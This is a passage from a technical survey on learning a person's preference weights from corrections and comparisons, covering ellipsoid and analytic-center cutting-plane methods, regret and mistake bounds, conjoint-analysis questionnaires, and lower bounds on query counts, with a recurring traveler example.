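They also tested the method with 17 volunteers from an engineering college, all new to the task. The volunteers used a keyboard to teach a simulated robot arm to avoid an obstacle and a simulated quadrotor to fly through a gate. Each person played five rounds of each game with directional corrections and five with an older method that also used the size of the correction.

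| | Directional corrections | Corrections with a size |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm: success rate | 98% | 80% |
| Robot arm: corrections per successful round | 3.7 | 11.2 |
| Quadrotor: success rate | 94% | 82% |
| Quadrotor: corrections per successful round | 3.3 | 12.2 |

In a further test with a real quadrotor, one newcomer needed three corrections to get it through a gate.

These counts are far below the theoretical limits, mainly because people stopped when the robot did what they wanted. In the pendulum simulation, the motion settled after about 10 corrections, while the weights took about 20. The games had no true weights to recover, so the study is evidence that people can give useful corrections and that the robot behaves well early on. It didn't test whether the robot would behave well in a different room with the weights it learned.

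### Adding up the losses

A mistake bound requires a threshold, and people don't apply thresholds consistently. Someone who corrects a loss smaller than ε shrinks the protected neighborhood without knowing it. We can instead drop the threshold and bound the regret, the sum of the losses w*·(x* − x_c) over all T decisions. This problem is called online inverse linear optimization, or contextual recommendation. In its standard form, the learner sees the person's own choice after every decision.

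Suppose w* and all outcomes have length at most 1, so no decision loses more than 2. The ellipsoid method then loses at most 2 for each mistake and at most ε for each other decision. Setting ε = 1/T gives a total loss of order d² log T. In *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms*, Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues improved this to order d log T. Their learner expands the candidate region by 1/T in every direction and queries the center of gravity of the expanded region. They also showed that querying the center of gravity of the unexpanded region gives a total loss of exp(O(d log d)), which doesn't depend on T but is enormous even for moderate d.

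The classical theorems were not enough, because they only count the queries until some hyperplane passes close to w*. The next hyperplane may be far away again, and each distant one can cause a large loss. The subtraction from the mistake proof links distance to loss. Since c·g ≤ 0, the loss w*·g is at most (w* − c)·g, which is the length of g times the distance from w* to the hyperplane through c. A small total distance therefore keeps the total loss small.

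Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel studied the same problem under the name contextual inverse optimization and bounded the learner's total loss at order d⁴ log T, according to the history in Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues (2026), *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization*. In *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025), Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues kept the total at d log T with an update that needs much less computation. All the polynomial bounds for unrestricted outcomes still grew with T, so they allowed small losses to continue indefinitely.

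That changed in 2026. Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret*, gave an efficient learner whose total loss is of order d however many decisions it makes. It stores an estimate p and a matrix H that records how much it has learned in each direction, starting from the identity. After a correction in the unit direction v, it computes

s = √(vᵀH⁻¹v), H⁺ = H + (τ/s)vvᵀ, p⁺ = p + α(H⁺)⁻¹v,

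where τ and α are constants of order 1/d. The estimate takes long steps in unexplored directions and short steps in familiar ones.

Because the additions to H are permanent, the learner must keep them small. Gupta and colleagues removed this restriction by deleting an addition once the estimate has moved far enough along its direction. Their learner's total loss stays below 13√d for every T. An automated AI system found the proof, and the proof checker Lean verified it. A few weeks earlier, *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) had given a randomized learner with total loss of order √d, but with a constant of about two million and no polynomial limit on the computation.

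No learner can do better than a total loss of order √d. An adversary can choose the sign of each weight by a coin flip, then present d pairs of opposite outcomes, one pair for each weight. The learner can only guess on each pair. On average half of the d guesses are wrong, and each wrong guess adds 2/√d to the loss, so the expected total is √d.

Because the total loss is at most 13√d, there can be at most 13√d/ε mistakes with a loss above ε. In the units of Amin and colleagues, where w* can be as long as √d, the limit becomes 13d/ε. This is lower than the ellipsoid bound when there are many features and ε is moderate, but it grows much faster as ε shrinks.

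The methods with the best current guarantees for learning from corrections, by Cai and colleagues and by Gupta and colleagues, do not keep a candidate region. They receive the same half-spaces as a cutting-plane method but never rule out any weights, which also limits the damage from a false correction.

### When the person's own choice is not the best

All the proofs so far assume the person replies with the best available outcome, but Cai and colleagues point out that theirs requires only w*·g ≥ 0, meaning that the person's choice is at least as good as the learner's. Under this weaker assumption, the bound limits the learner's loss relative to what the person actually did.

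The benchmark used to measure loss matters here. Gollapudi and colleagues studied users who see a short list of recommendations and pick something at least as good as anything on it, and they measured loss against the best option available. With two recommendations and exponentially many options, they proved that every learner's total loss grows in proportion to T until the loss is exponential in d. For example, a traveler who always replies with a slightly better route can teach the app to match those replies, but the app may never learn about an excellent route that neither of them chose.

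People also sometimes choose something worse than the recommendation. Let D be the total amount by which the person's choices fall short of the best ones. *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (Sakaue, 2026) bounds the learner's total loss relative to the person's choices by order √d + d^(1/4)√D, and the learner doesn't need to know D. The 2025 bound for such choices was of order d log T + √(D d log T). If the person's choices fall short by a fixed amount on average, D grows in proportion to T, so the learner's total relative loss grows at most like √T and its average shrinks to zero. The learner may then be choosing only about as well as the person does, including the person's lapses.

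### Late mistakes and unnoticed ones

A limit on the number of mistakes doesn't limit when they happen, and an adversary could delay the last few indefinitely. An app that has planned city trips for a year without a correction can still fail on the first trip that involves a ferry. The lack of corrections shows that recent tasks were easy for the current weights, but the ellipsoid may still be large in directions those tasks never tested.

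A finite total loss doesn't guarantee a finite number of errors, since infinitely many losses can have a finite sum if they shrink fast enough. Sakaue notes that his √d bound doesn't guarantee finitely many suboptimal recommendations. In *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (2026), Kitaoka proves that the number of mistakes is finite, though the last one can come at any time. The proof assumes that the outcomes have whole-number entries within a fixed range, the best outcome is always unique, and the weights are nonnegative and add up to 1.

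The ellipsoid learner also treats silence as approval. If the person misses a mistake, the learner keeps the same center and will repeat its choice when the task returns. The theorem remains true, but it then limits only the number of corrections, and the number of actual mistakes has no limit. Amin and colleagues say that a suboptimal policy arguably shouldn't count as a mistake if the person doesn't notice it. That seems reasonable for a traveler's taste in routes, but it is much harder to accept for a treatment whose harm appears months later.

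They also point out that the person only has to signal whether the loss exceeds ε, not estimate its size. But the person still has to compare the proposal with the best alternative. For example, a traveler who doesn't know about the direct train has no reason to object to a route with three changes.

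## Choosing questions with the analytic center

A person who corrects a learner decides the direction of the cut. A learner that writes its own comparisons has to choose both the direction and a point to cut through. The analytic center method gets both from a single function, whose minimum is the point and whose curvature there shows roughly in which direction the candidate region is longest.

### The barrier and its center

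Suppose the weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. For answer j, let a_j be the features of the outcome the person picked minus those of the other outcome, so every surviving w satisfies a_j·w ≥ 0. The logarithmic barrier is

Φ(w) = −Σᵢ log wᵢ − Σⱼ log(a_j·w).

Each number inside a logarithm is a slack, the room w has left before it breaks that constraint. As w approaches a face of the region, one slack goes to zero and the barrier rises without limit. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so the barrier is lowest where the product of the slacks is largest. Each slack is the distance to a face times a constant, so the same point also maximizes the product of the distances, which makes it the analytic center. Before the first answer, all the weights are equal at this center.

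Newton's method finds the center quickly. Let s_j be the slack of constraint j at the current point, and count the nonnegativity constraints among the a_j. The barrier's gradient and its matrix of second derivatives are

g = −Σ a_j/s_j and H = Σ a_j a_jᵀ/s_j².

Each step replaces w with w − H⁻¹g, adjusted so that the weights still add up to 1. In *Polynomial interior point cutting plane methods*, Mitchell (2001) counts a point as close enough to the center when gᵀH⁻¹g is at most 1/16. One step is enough from any point where this value is at most 1/4. After a cut through the old center, a fixed number of steps leads to the new center, so a person answering questions would not notice a delay.

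In the traveler example with two weights, a for a minute and 1 − a for a dollar, the first answer showed that a ≤ 0.5. The barrier is then −log a − log(1 − a) − log(1 − 2a), up to a constant. Newton's method, started at the midpoint of the remaining interval, 0.25, gives 0.2105 after one step and 0.2113 after two, which matches the analytic center to four decimal places.

The analytic center isn't at the midpoint because the old constraint a ≤ 1 still contributes a term, although it no longer restricts anything. The center therefore depends on how the learner describes the region as well as on its shape. Mitchell gives an extreme case, the interval from −1 to 1 with the upper limit written down a hundred times. The repetition moves the analytic center to −0.98, where a cut might remove only 1% of the interval, but moves the volumetric center only to −0.65. A learner that asks many similar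 questions can shift the center in the same way.

### From the center to a question

The matrix H also describes the region's shape. With n constraints and center c, the ellipsoid of points with (w − c)ᵀH(w − c) ≤ 1 lies inside the region, and the same ellipsoid enlarged by a factor of n about c contains it. The ellipsoid is longest in the direction where H is smallest, which is also where the barrier is flattest, so this direction is a reasonable guess at the region's longest direction.

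Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization*, build their questions from this direction. They choose the unit vector z perpendicular to c that minimizes zᵀHz, then compare two outcomes that differ along z and have the same value at the center. Setting the step size τ to γ/√(4 − γ²) puts the outcomes a chosen distance γ apart, if the cap on τ allows it. This z matches the longest axis only approximately, partly because it is perpendicular to c, while differences between candidates are perpendicular to the vector of ones.

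Suppose the traveler now weighs three features: tens of minutes saved, tens of dollars saved, and changes of trains avoided. At first the barrier is equally flat in every direction, so the learner might ask whether saving ten minutes is worth ten dollars. The traveler says no. The center moves to (0.158, 0.592, 0.250), where saving ten minutes is worth $2.68 and avoiding a change is worth $4.23. The barrier is now flattest along (−0.04, −0.38, 0.93), so the learner next asks whether avoiding one change is worth an extra $4.10 and about half a minute.

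The first question was about time and money, and the second is about the feature whose weight is most uncertain. The second is also hard to answer, because the options differ in value by less than 30 cents for a traveler who values a minute at 40 cents and a change at $4.

### Polyhedral questions in market research

Market researchers worked out this method about two decades earlier. In conjoint analysis, people judge products described by their features, and the researcher infers how much each feature matters to them. *Fast polyhedral adaptive conjoint estimation* (Toubia, Simester and colleagues, 2003) introduced "polyhedral" questions for surveys in which people say which product they prefer and by how much. Each such answer gives an equation instead of an inequality, so the region of possible weights loses a dimension each time. After enough questions, no weights fit all the answers.

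Toubia, Hauser and Simester (2004), in *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, adapted the idea to plain choices. They wanted cuts that split the region about evenly and run across its longest axis. Finding the longest line segment in a polytope is intractable in high dimensions, so they used the longest axis of the ellipsoid around the analytic center.

That axis meets the boundary of the region at two points, which represent two imaginary customers with very different tastes. For each customer, the algorithm finds the product that customer values most, among products whose value under the center's weights stays within a set limit. Both products come close to the limit, so they have nearly the same value at the center. For a screen with four products, the algorithm uses the two longest axes and four imaginary customers. Real products come with fixed options, so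 the cuts only pass close to the center.

Toubia and colleagues simulated surveys of 16 such screens. When the simulated customers had similar tastes and answered accurately, questions tailored to earlier answers gave an error of 42% of the average weight, compared with 69% for a standard fixed set of questions. When tastes were similar but answers were noisy, the fixed set did better, with an error of 96% compared with 103%. Tailored questions are less useful when the answers they are based on are wrong.

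They also surveyed 354 potential students about executive education programs, showing each person 12 screens. Estimates from a person's first few answers predicted the later ones about as well as guessing among four options, as expected if every question splits the remaining region evenly. The survey used only polyhedral questions, so it couldn't compare them with another method. In *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007) acknowledged that response errors propagate through the original method and developed a probabilistic version.

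*Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall*, from November 2026, extends the method beyond linear preferences to prospect theory, in which people value gains and losses along an S-shaped curve and distort probabilities. The paper approximates each unknown curve with straight pieces, describes it by the increments from one breakpoint to the next, and cuts the space of possible increments. Comparing two gambles generally gives a constraint that multiplies unknown values by unknown distorted probabilities, so the paper uses four types of question whose answers give linear constraints. Its risk measure uses the whole surviving region instead of a central estimate, setting the capital that a financial position needs at the largest amount that any surviving set of curves would require.

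### Do the classical bounds carry over?

Two papers from 2026 disagree about how many answers this method needs. Shi and Knox state that fitting d weights takes order d log κ preference queries with either center, where κ is again dR/ε. Zilberstein and colleagues write that the analytic-center method has no bounded query complexity for reaching a given error. Both papers cite the theorem that Atkinson and Vaidya (1995) proved in *A cutting plane algorithm for convex programming that uses analytic centers*.

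The theorem assumes that the target set contains a ball of radius 2^(−L) and lies in a cube of side 2^(L+1). Under these assumptions, the algorithm needs on the order of dL² oracle calls. Since L is about half of log₂(R/ε), the number of calls grows with the square of that logarithm, which confirms the figure Lee and colleagues list.

The constants hidden in the bound are also large. In Mitchell's version of the proof, one of the conditions for concluding that no target ball exists is that the polytope has 2,700dL constraints. With ten weights and a target radius one hundredth of the starting radius, that is about 90,000 constraints, so the bound describes how the count grows but isn't useful for planning a survey.

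The theorem also requires the algorithm to drop a constraint when the center has moved well away from it and the inner ellipsoid doesn't come near it. Otherwise, old constraints can keep pushing the center to one side, as in Mitchell's interval. Dadush, Hojny and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Method for Convex Optimization in the Oracle Model*, point out that the bound with the squared logarithm holds for variants that drop constraints, while the more practical variants have worse guarantees. For minimizing a function over a ball, the known bound for the standard variant grows roughly as 1/ε². The procedures that Shi and Knox and Zilberstein and colleagues describe don't drop any answers, so this theorem would not cover them even with a true separation oracle.

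Pruning would be easy to add, since a learner could compute the center from a shortened list of answers and still use the full list to decide which weights to keep. The target ball is the more serious problem.

### A region can be tiny and still long

Atkinson and Vaidya's algorithm stops when a queried point lies in the target set K, or when the remaining region can no longer hold a ball of radius ε. Mitchell describes two ways to detect the second case. Either the number of constraints grows so large that the region must have a tiny volume, or one slack at the center becomes so small that the region must be very thin, because its width across a face is at most n times the slack there. Every cut has kept all of K, so if the region can't hold the ball, K can't either.

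With comparisons, the second case proves nothing, because correct answers guarantee only that w* stays in the region, not that a ball around it does. The region can therefore become too thin to contain a ball while w* is still inside and the learner is still far from w*.

For example, suppose the initial region is a square with sides of length 1, w* is the point (0.3, 0.7), and the learner always cuts vertically through the middle of the remaining region. Every cut is central and every answer is correct. After 20 answers, the area is 2^(−20), less than a millionth of the original, but the region is still 1 unit tall because no question has tested the second coordinate.

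Let K be the ball of radius 0.01 around w*. The first five cuts miss it, and the sixth, at 0.297, goes through it. The strip is then 1/64 wide, too thin to contain a ball of that radius, so the classical algorithm would report that K doesn't exist. Yet all the points it queried were at height 0.5, at least 0.2 away from w*. Using analytic centers would not help, because the barrier for a rectangle is a sum of one function per coordinate, so vertical cuts never change the center's height.

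Shi and Knox argue that inventing trajectories lets them guarantee how much volume each question removes. This guarantee holds for cuts through the center of gravity, but it doesn't bound the error in the weights. They say how to find the center but give no rule for choosing the direction of the hyperplane through it, so their description allows the vertical cuts in the square. The bound of order d log κ preference queries therefore doesn't follow for either the center of gravity or the analytic center.

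Their starting region causes a similar problem. It is a cube with one corner at the origin, and all their cuts pass through the origin, so the region always stretches from that corner to the far side of the cube. This length is harmless because it only reflects the overall scale of the weights, which they normalize at the end. But it keeps the region from shrinking to a small ball, even if the learner chooses every direction well.

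Zilberstein and colleagues are right that the method has no guarantee, but for their version this means only that a proof is missing. Their version cuts along the flattest direction, so it would not slice the square the same way 20 times. After the first vertical cut, the region is taller than it is wide, so the next cut would be horizontal. They call the rule a heuristic and report that the method can stall at high accuracy, when new answers no longer reduce the region's diameter.

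### A certificate after the fact

The diameter is the distance between the two points of the region that are farthest apart. If every answer is correct, w* is always in the region. Once the diameter is at most ε, any surviving w is therefore within ε of w*. The learner's estimate of an outcome's value is then also within ε, for every outcome vector of length 1, because

|w·x − w*·x| ≤ ‖w − w*‖ × ‖x‖ ≤ ε.

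This argument works for any way of choosing questions. In the two-weight example, three answers left a between 0.25 and 0.375. The weight vector is (a, 1 − a), so the diameter is 0.125 × √2, or about 0.18. In the square, the diameter would stay above 1, which would show that the search hadn't finished.

Computing the diameter exactly is hard, so Zilberstein and colleagues put a box around the region and use its diagonal. They find the box by solving two linear programs per weight, one for the smallest surviving value and one for the largest. No side can be longer than the region's diameter, so the diagonal overstates the diameter by a factor of at most √d. With six weights, that factor is about 2.4. The overestimate could make the learner ask a few extra questions, but it never makes the learner stop too early.

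Researchers can't use the certificate to predict how long the questioning will take, so they can promise participants a certain accuracy or a certain number of questions, but not both.

A learner that only has to choose among known options may be able to stop while the region of surviving weights is still long. For its current choice x, it can compute the largest loss, w·(x′ − x), over all surviving weights w and all alternatives x′. If this is at most ε, no further answer could reveal a loss greater than ε. Zilberstein and colleagues needed the stronger certificate because they wanted weights that would still be useful when the set of feasible policies changed.

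### Directions that bring a guarantee back

In the square, alternating between vertical and horizontal cuts solves the problem, and twenty answers leave a square with sides of about 0.001. In higher dimensions, a proof based on the ellipsoid update uses the same idea.

With d free weights, the search starts from a ball of radius R that contains w*. Each question cuts the current ellipsoid through its center, perpendicular to its longest axis. The update shortens that axis and slightly lengthens the others, without rotating any of them. The uncut axes are now longer, so the learner cuts one of those next. After d answers it has cut every axis once, and the ellipsoid is a ball again. Its radius has been multiplied by the same factor as the volume in a single update, which is at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))).

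About 2d(d + 1) ln(R/ε) answers therefore shrink the ball to radius ε. For ten free weights and R/ε = 100, the exact factor gives 920 answers. This proof needs no protected ball around w* because it tracks the lengths of the ellipsoid's axes directly, and w* is always inside the ellipsoid.

With the center of gravity, a learner can reduce the count to order d log(dR/ε) by creating a protected ball itself. After each answer, it discards only weights on the wrong side of the hyperplane by more than a small margin r. If the starting region extends at least r beyond every possible w*, a ball of radius r around w* remains after every cut.

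The learner always cuts across the region's widest direction. As long as the region is much wider than dr in that direction, the margin hardly matters, and each answer removes a constant share of the volume. The volume can't fall below that of the ball, so this can happen only on the order of d log(R/r) times. By then the region's greatest width, which equals its diameter because the region is convex, has fallen to order dr. Choosing r proportional to ε/d gives the bound. If the learner asked about a narrow direction instead, the margin could be wider than the region, and the answer might remove nothing.

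The flattest direction of the barrier takes less computation to find than the widest direction of the region, but the proof doesn't apply when the learner uses it as a substitute. The inner and outer ellipsoids differ by a factor of n, the number of constraints, which grows with every answer the learner keeps. With six weights and 30 answers there are 36 constraints, so the region could reach anywhere from 1 to 36 times as far as the inner ellipsoid in a given direction, and the ellipsoid's longest axis may not be the region's widest direction. Zilberstein and colleagues therefore stop using the analytic center after a fixed number of questions and, if the diameter is still too large, switch to a slower method with a proven question count.

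All these rules assume that the learner can ask the question they select. When it must choose from a fixed set of pairs, there may be no pair whose hyperplane cuts across the region's long direction. Opran and Loudni (2025), in *Geometry-Aware Active Learning of Pattern Rankings via Choquet-Based Aggregation*, search a fixed collection for a pair whose hyperplane passes close to a center of the region. If no hyperplane cuts the largest ball centered there that fits in the region, their search returns no question, even though the region may still be long.

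## How few comparisons suffice when every answer is right

Nobody has proved how many questions the analytic-center method needs, and the ellipsoid argument needs 920 answers to find ten free weights. As a benchmark for such figures, the minimum number of comparisons any learner needs grows like d log(1/ε), and some simple methods come close to it.

### A lower bound for every method

Scheinberg and Xiong prove the bound with an adversary. A comparison of outcomes p and q gives only the sign of w*·(p − q), so each question splits the remaining directions for w* on the sphere into two parts. The adversary gives whichever answer keeps the part with the larger area, without fixing w* in advance. Every direction that remains agrees with all the answers. After t answers, at least 2^(−t) of the sphere's area remains.

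Now take any remaining direction c and draw a cap around it that covers 2^(−(t+1)) of the sphere. The remaining area is at least twice the cap's, so some other remaining direction ĉ lies outside the cap. The learner can't tell c and ĉ apart, and the angle between them is larger than the cap's angular radius α, which satisfies

∫₀^α sin^(d−2) θ dθ = 2^(−(t+1)) ∫₀^π sin^(d−2) θ dθ.

Because sin θ ≤ θ, the left side is at most α^(d−1)/(d − 1). The integral on the right is at least √(2π/d). Therefore α^(d−1) ≥ (d − 1)√(2π/d) × 2^(−(t+1)), and since the factor in front is at least 1,

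α ≥ 2^(−(t+1)/(d−1)).

A learner that promises an error of at most ε has to give one estimate that is within ε of both c and ĉ. This is possible only if the angle between them is at most πε, so the learner needs

t > (d − 1) log₂(1/(πε)) − 1.

For ten weights and ε = 0.01, that means at least 44 comparisons. Choosing questions at random doesn't help a learner that must always succeed, because the adversary can defeat every sequence of random choices.

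A direct count gives a higher figure. After t questions, the learner has seen one of 2^t sequences of answers, so it has at most 2^t possible estimates. Exact ties take up no area, so they don't change the count. Caps of radius ε around these estimates must cover the whole sphere. With ten weights and ε = 0.01, each cap covers about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁹ of the sphere, so the learner needs at least 63 answers.

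If the weights can't be negative, their direction lies in one of the sphere's 2^d orthants. The count then falls by d, from 63 to 53, because the learner no longer has to find the sign of each weight. It falls further, to 42, if we scale the weights to add up to 1 and measure the error on that scale, where the vectors are shorter.

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein and colleagues prove a lower bound of order d log(1/ε) on this last scale. They show that there are at least c(1/ε)^(d−1) possible weight vectors spaced so widely that no estimate can be within ε of two of them. They call c a constant, but it depends on d and shrinks roughly like d^(−d/2). The bound therefore has its stated form only when ε is well below 1/√d. With 100 features and weights drawn uniformly from the possible set, a guess of equal weights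 is typically off by only about 0.1 before the first question.

### Binary search, one attribute at a time

Ge and colleagues come close to the lower bound with a method that needs no center. They assume nonnegative weights that add up to 1, and choose d − 1 perpendicular axes within that flat set. Along each axis, the learner keeps an interval that contains the coordinate of w*, and each question halves the interval. The learner moves to the next axis once the interval is at most 2ε/√(d − 1) long. At the end, w* lies in a box whose center is at most ε from any corner.

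The traveler example has three features: tens of minutes saved, tens of dollars saved, and changes of trains avoided. One possible axis is the difference between the first two weights, w₁ − w₂, which initially lies between −1 and 1.

- To test whether w₁ − w₂ ≥ 0, the learner asks whether saving ten minutes is worth $10. The traveler says no, which leaves −1 to 0.
- To test whether w₁ − w₂ ≥ −0.5, it uses the fact that the weights add up to 1 and rewrites the condition as 3w₁ − w₂ + w₃ ≥ 0. It asks whether saving 30 minutes and one change is worth $10. At 40 cents a minute and $4 a change, that is worth $16, so the traveler says yes.
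- To test whether w₁ − w₂ ≥ −0.25, it asks whether saving 50 minutes and one change is worth $30. It is worth only $24, so the interval is now −0.5 to −0.25. The true value is −1/3.

The perpendicular axis runs along w₃, so the learner then finds the weight of a change in the same way.

The set of possible weights is at most √2 long in any direction. With ten weights and ε = 0.01, each of the nine axes takes at most eight questions, or at most 72 in total. The lower bound on this scale was 42, so no method could save more than 30 questions in the worst case. In general, the number of questions is of order d log(d/ε).

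Thin regions are not a problem here, because each question halves one known side of the box. However, the learner ignores whatever an answer about one axis implies about the others. The method also works with some rounding of the outcomes. If the cut misses the midpoint by up to a tenth of the interval, each answer still removes at least two fifths of the interval.

If some weights may be negative, the learner can use Scheinberg and Xiong's bisection in planes, which is guaranteed to reach the same accuracy with ten features in at most 127 comparisons.

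### When the learner cannot choose the direction

A rail app may have just one faster train to offer, so it can vary the surcharge but not the minutes or changes saved. The traveler's answer then shows whether the package's value to them, w*·u, is above or below the surcharge. This is the prediction problem of Lobel and colleagues, whose examples are product prices and drug doses. The packages u may arrive in any order. The learner is told only whether its guess was too high, not whether it made a mistake, meaning an error above ε.

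Cutting through the center of gravity can cause so many mistakes here when the region is long and thin. Suppose the region has one corner at the origin and one along each of k axes, with length 1 along one axis and very small lengths along the other k − 1. Its center of gravity is only 1/(k + 1) of the way along the long side. An adversary can make each cut shorten that side by only this fraction, so reducing its length to ε takes about k log(1/ε) cuts. A few tilted cuts then produce the same shape with one more axis, and the adversary starts again. Summed over all k, the number of cuts is of order d² log(1/ε).

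Their projected-volume algorithm avoids this by changing the shape before it computes the center. It keeps a list of perpendicular directions in which the region is already thin. It projects the region onto the remaining, wide directions and extends that projection by the region's full width along each thin one. Lobel and colleagues call this step cylindrification. In the example, it turns the region into a box, whose center is halfway along the long side. The learner cuts the original region through that point.

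The proof tracks the volume of the shadow. The algorithm treats a direction as thin when the region's width in that direction is at most δ, which is of order ε²/d³. Whenever the learner could be making a mistake, its cut removes at least 1/e², or about 13.5%, of the shadow's volume. When another direction becomes thin, the shadow loses a dimension and its volume can grow by a factor of up to d(d + 1)²/δ, but this happens at most d times. As long as any wide direction remains, the volume can't fall below roughly (δ/d)^(2d). Taking logarithms shows that the learner makes at most order d log(d/ε) mistakes.

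No learner can do much better, even if it knows the packages in advance. If the packages cycle through d perpendicular directions, the learner faces d separate binary searches and makes on the order of d log(1/(ε√d)) mistakes in total.

This guarantee covers predictions, not weights, and the total number of questions has no limit, since the bound counts only mistakes.

### Finding the best item by sorting

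A learner with a fixed list of outcomes may only need to find the best item on the list. *Combinatorial Optimization using Comparison Oracles* (Cohen-Addad, d'Orsi and colleagues, 2025) shows that this takes surprisingly few comparisons, because a few answers can settle many others. For example, someone who would rather save 40 minutes than save 20 minutes and $10 must value 20 minutes at more than $10. The learner can then infer, without asking, that they would also rather save 40 minutes than save $20.

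Suppose a person has ranked y₁, y₂, …, y_m from best to worst. Then w*·(y_i − y_(i+1)) ≥ 0 for each neighboring pair. If y₁ − x is a sum of these differences with nonnegative coefficients, x can't beat y₁. All such sums form a cone called the envelope of the ranking. The conic dimension k of a list is the length of the longest sequence of its items in which the ranking of the earlier items never determines how the next one compares with the first.

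Their iterative sieving algorithm repeats three steps on a list of N items.

1. Put each item in a sample with probability 2k/N, which gives about 2k items.
2. Have the person sort the sample, using order k log k comparisons.
3. Discard every item that the ranking proves to be no better than the sample's best.

On average, each round discards at least half the list. Suppose we go through all N items from best to worst and decide at random whether each one joins the sample. An item is unsettled if the sampled items before it don't prove that it loses to the first. Whenever an unsettled item joins the sample, it extends a sequence of the kind that defines k, so at most k of them can join. Each joins with probability 2k/N, so the expected number of unsettled items is at most k/(2k/N) = N/2, and the learner can discard the rest.

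The whole search takes on the order of k log k log N comparisons. If the items are packages built from n optional parts, k is on the order of n log n, so the learner can find the best package with n² comparisons, up to logarithmic factors, even if there are 2^n packages. The computation can still take exponential time, since finding the best package may be NP-hard even when the weights are known.

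Cohen-Addad and colleagues also use comparisons in an ellipsoid search. The learner takes the center c of the current ellipsoid and finds the best item under c, along with a short ranking that would prove it best. It asks the person about each neighboring pair in that ranking. If they agree with every pair, the item is their favorite too, and the search ends. Any disagreement gives a cut that separates c from w*.

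This group of comparisons is a true separation oracle. The target is the set of all weights that agree with the person's strict preferences among the items, and the cut made after a disagreement never removes any of it. Because the list of items is finite and each item is described by finitely many digits, the target can't be arbitrarily small. If each item takes b bits to write down, the search ends after on the order of d³b rounds, each with fewer than k comparisons. For packages, the total is d⁵ comparisons up to logarithmic factors. This is many more than sieving uses, but the method needs no randomness and runs efficiently for some problems where sieving might not.

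### From the best item to the weights

Zilberstein and colleagues adapt sieving to find weights. They scale w* to a vector u* of length 1 and let the items be outcome profiles of length 1. No vector of length 1 has a larger product with u* than u* itself, so u* is the person's favorite profile. Finding that profile therefore gives the scaled weights.

The learner can't list every profile, so it uses a grid in which some profile lies within ε/√2 of u*. For vectors of length 1,

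1 − x·u* = ½‖x − u*‖²,

so the best profile on the grid has a value within ε²/4 of the maximum. Sieving with a further tolerance of ε²/4 returns a profile whose value is within ε²/2 of the maximum, and the same formula puts it within ε of u*.

The grid has about (1/ε)^d profiles, and its approximate conic dimension is of order d log(1/ε) if ε is at most about 1/d. The expected number of comparisons is therefore of order

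d² log²(1/ε) log(d log(1/ε)).

This is roughly the square of the lower bound, and the constants are large too. For six weights and ε = 0.05, the general bound on the conic dimension is 118. A round that samples 236 profiles needs about 1,600 comparisons to sort them, and the grid contains millions of profiles, so the theorem allows for many rounds. Zilberstein and colleagues use far fewer questions in practice, but the proven count is not a reason to choose this method over binary search.

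The hybrid algorithm starts with up to T analytic-center questions and turns to sieving only if the surviving weights are still too far apart. It then picks the grid profile closest in direction to the last center and discards every profile that can't beat it under any surviving weights. In each round of sieving, it combines the new ranking with the earlier cuts, which lets it discard profiles that neither could rule out alone.

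The hybrid needs at most T more questions than the bound for sieving. The proof does not use the fact that the early cuts remove profiles, so the improvement over plain sieving has been shown in experiments but not proved.

### Chosen and random questions

All these methods adapt their questions to earlier answers, though projected volume adapts only the threshold. When Ge and colleagues' learner receives randomly drawn pairs instead of choosing them, it needs order (d + log(1/η))/ε correctly answered pairs to predict a person's answers to new pairs from the same source, with an error rate of at most ε and a failure probability of at most η. This holds for any source.

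The proof that the learner may never discover the weights uses pairs in which one trip is both faster and cheaper than the other. Under any nonnegative weights, the person chooses the faster, cheaper trip. The learner therefore predicts every answer correctly from the start, but the answers contain no information about how the person trades time for money. The weights could count only time or only money, and these two weight vectors are √2 apart, so any estimate is at least √2/2 away from one of them.

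Better data makes it possible to learn the weights, but the learner still needs many answers. If the differences between outcomes point in uniformly random directions, two weight vectors at an angle θ disagree on a fraction θ/π of the pairs, so accurate predictions imply accurate weights. But once the remaining candidates are within 0.01 radians of each other, at most about one random pair in 314 separates any given two. The number of answers needed therefore grows like 1/ε, whereas for a learner that writes its own questions it grows like log(1/ε).

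The table lists the proven numbers of comparisons when every answer is correct. N is the number of items, k is their conic dimension, and b is the number of bits in an item's description.

| Method | Proven count | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Any method (Scheinberg and Xiong) | More than (d − 1) log₂(1/(πε)) − 1 comparisons | Necessary for the direction of w* within ε |
| Attribute-wise binary search (Ge and colleagues) | Order d log(d/ε) comparisons | Nonnegative weights within ε |
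| Bisection in planes (Scheinberg and Xiong) | (d − 1)⌈log₂(51√(d − 1)/ε)⌉ + 1 comparisons | Direction of weights of any sign within ε |
| Projected volume (Lobel and colleagues) | Order d log(d/ε) mistakes | Predicted values within ε, apart from the mistakes |
| Iterative sieving (Cohen-Addad and colleagues) | Order k log k log N comparisons | The best item on a list |
| Ellipsoid search with rankings (Cohen-Addad and colleagues) | Order d³bk comparisons | The best item on a list |
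| Sieving for weights (Zilberstein and colleagues) | Order d² log²(1/ε) log(d log(1/ε)) comparisons on average | Nonnegative weights within ε |
| Hybrid (Zilberstein and colleagues) | The count for sieving plus T | Nonnegative weights within ε |
| Random pairs (Ge and colleagues) | Order (d + log(1/η))/ε comparisons | Predicted answers to similar pairs, but not always the weights |

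## Answers that are right up to a fixed tolerance

All these counts assume that no answer ever contradicts w*. A milder assumption lets the person pick the worse outcome, but only when the two outcomes are nearly equal in value. The tolerance δ is the largest difference at which this can happen. If the person prefers x to y, the learner then knows only that

w*·(x − y) ≥ −δ.

If the person says the pair is too close to call, the learner knows that |w*·(x − y)| ≤ δ. When the difference is within this tolerance, the answers can follow any pattern, including the one least helpful to the learner.

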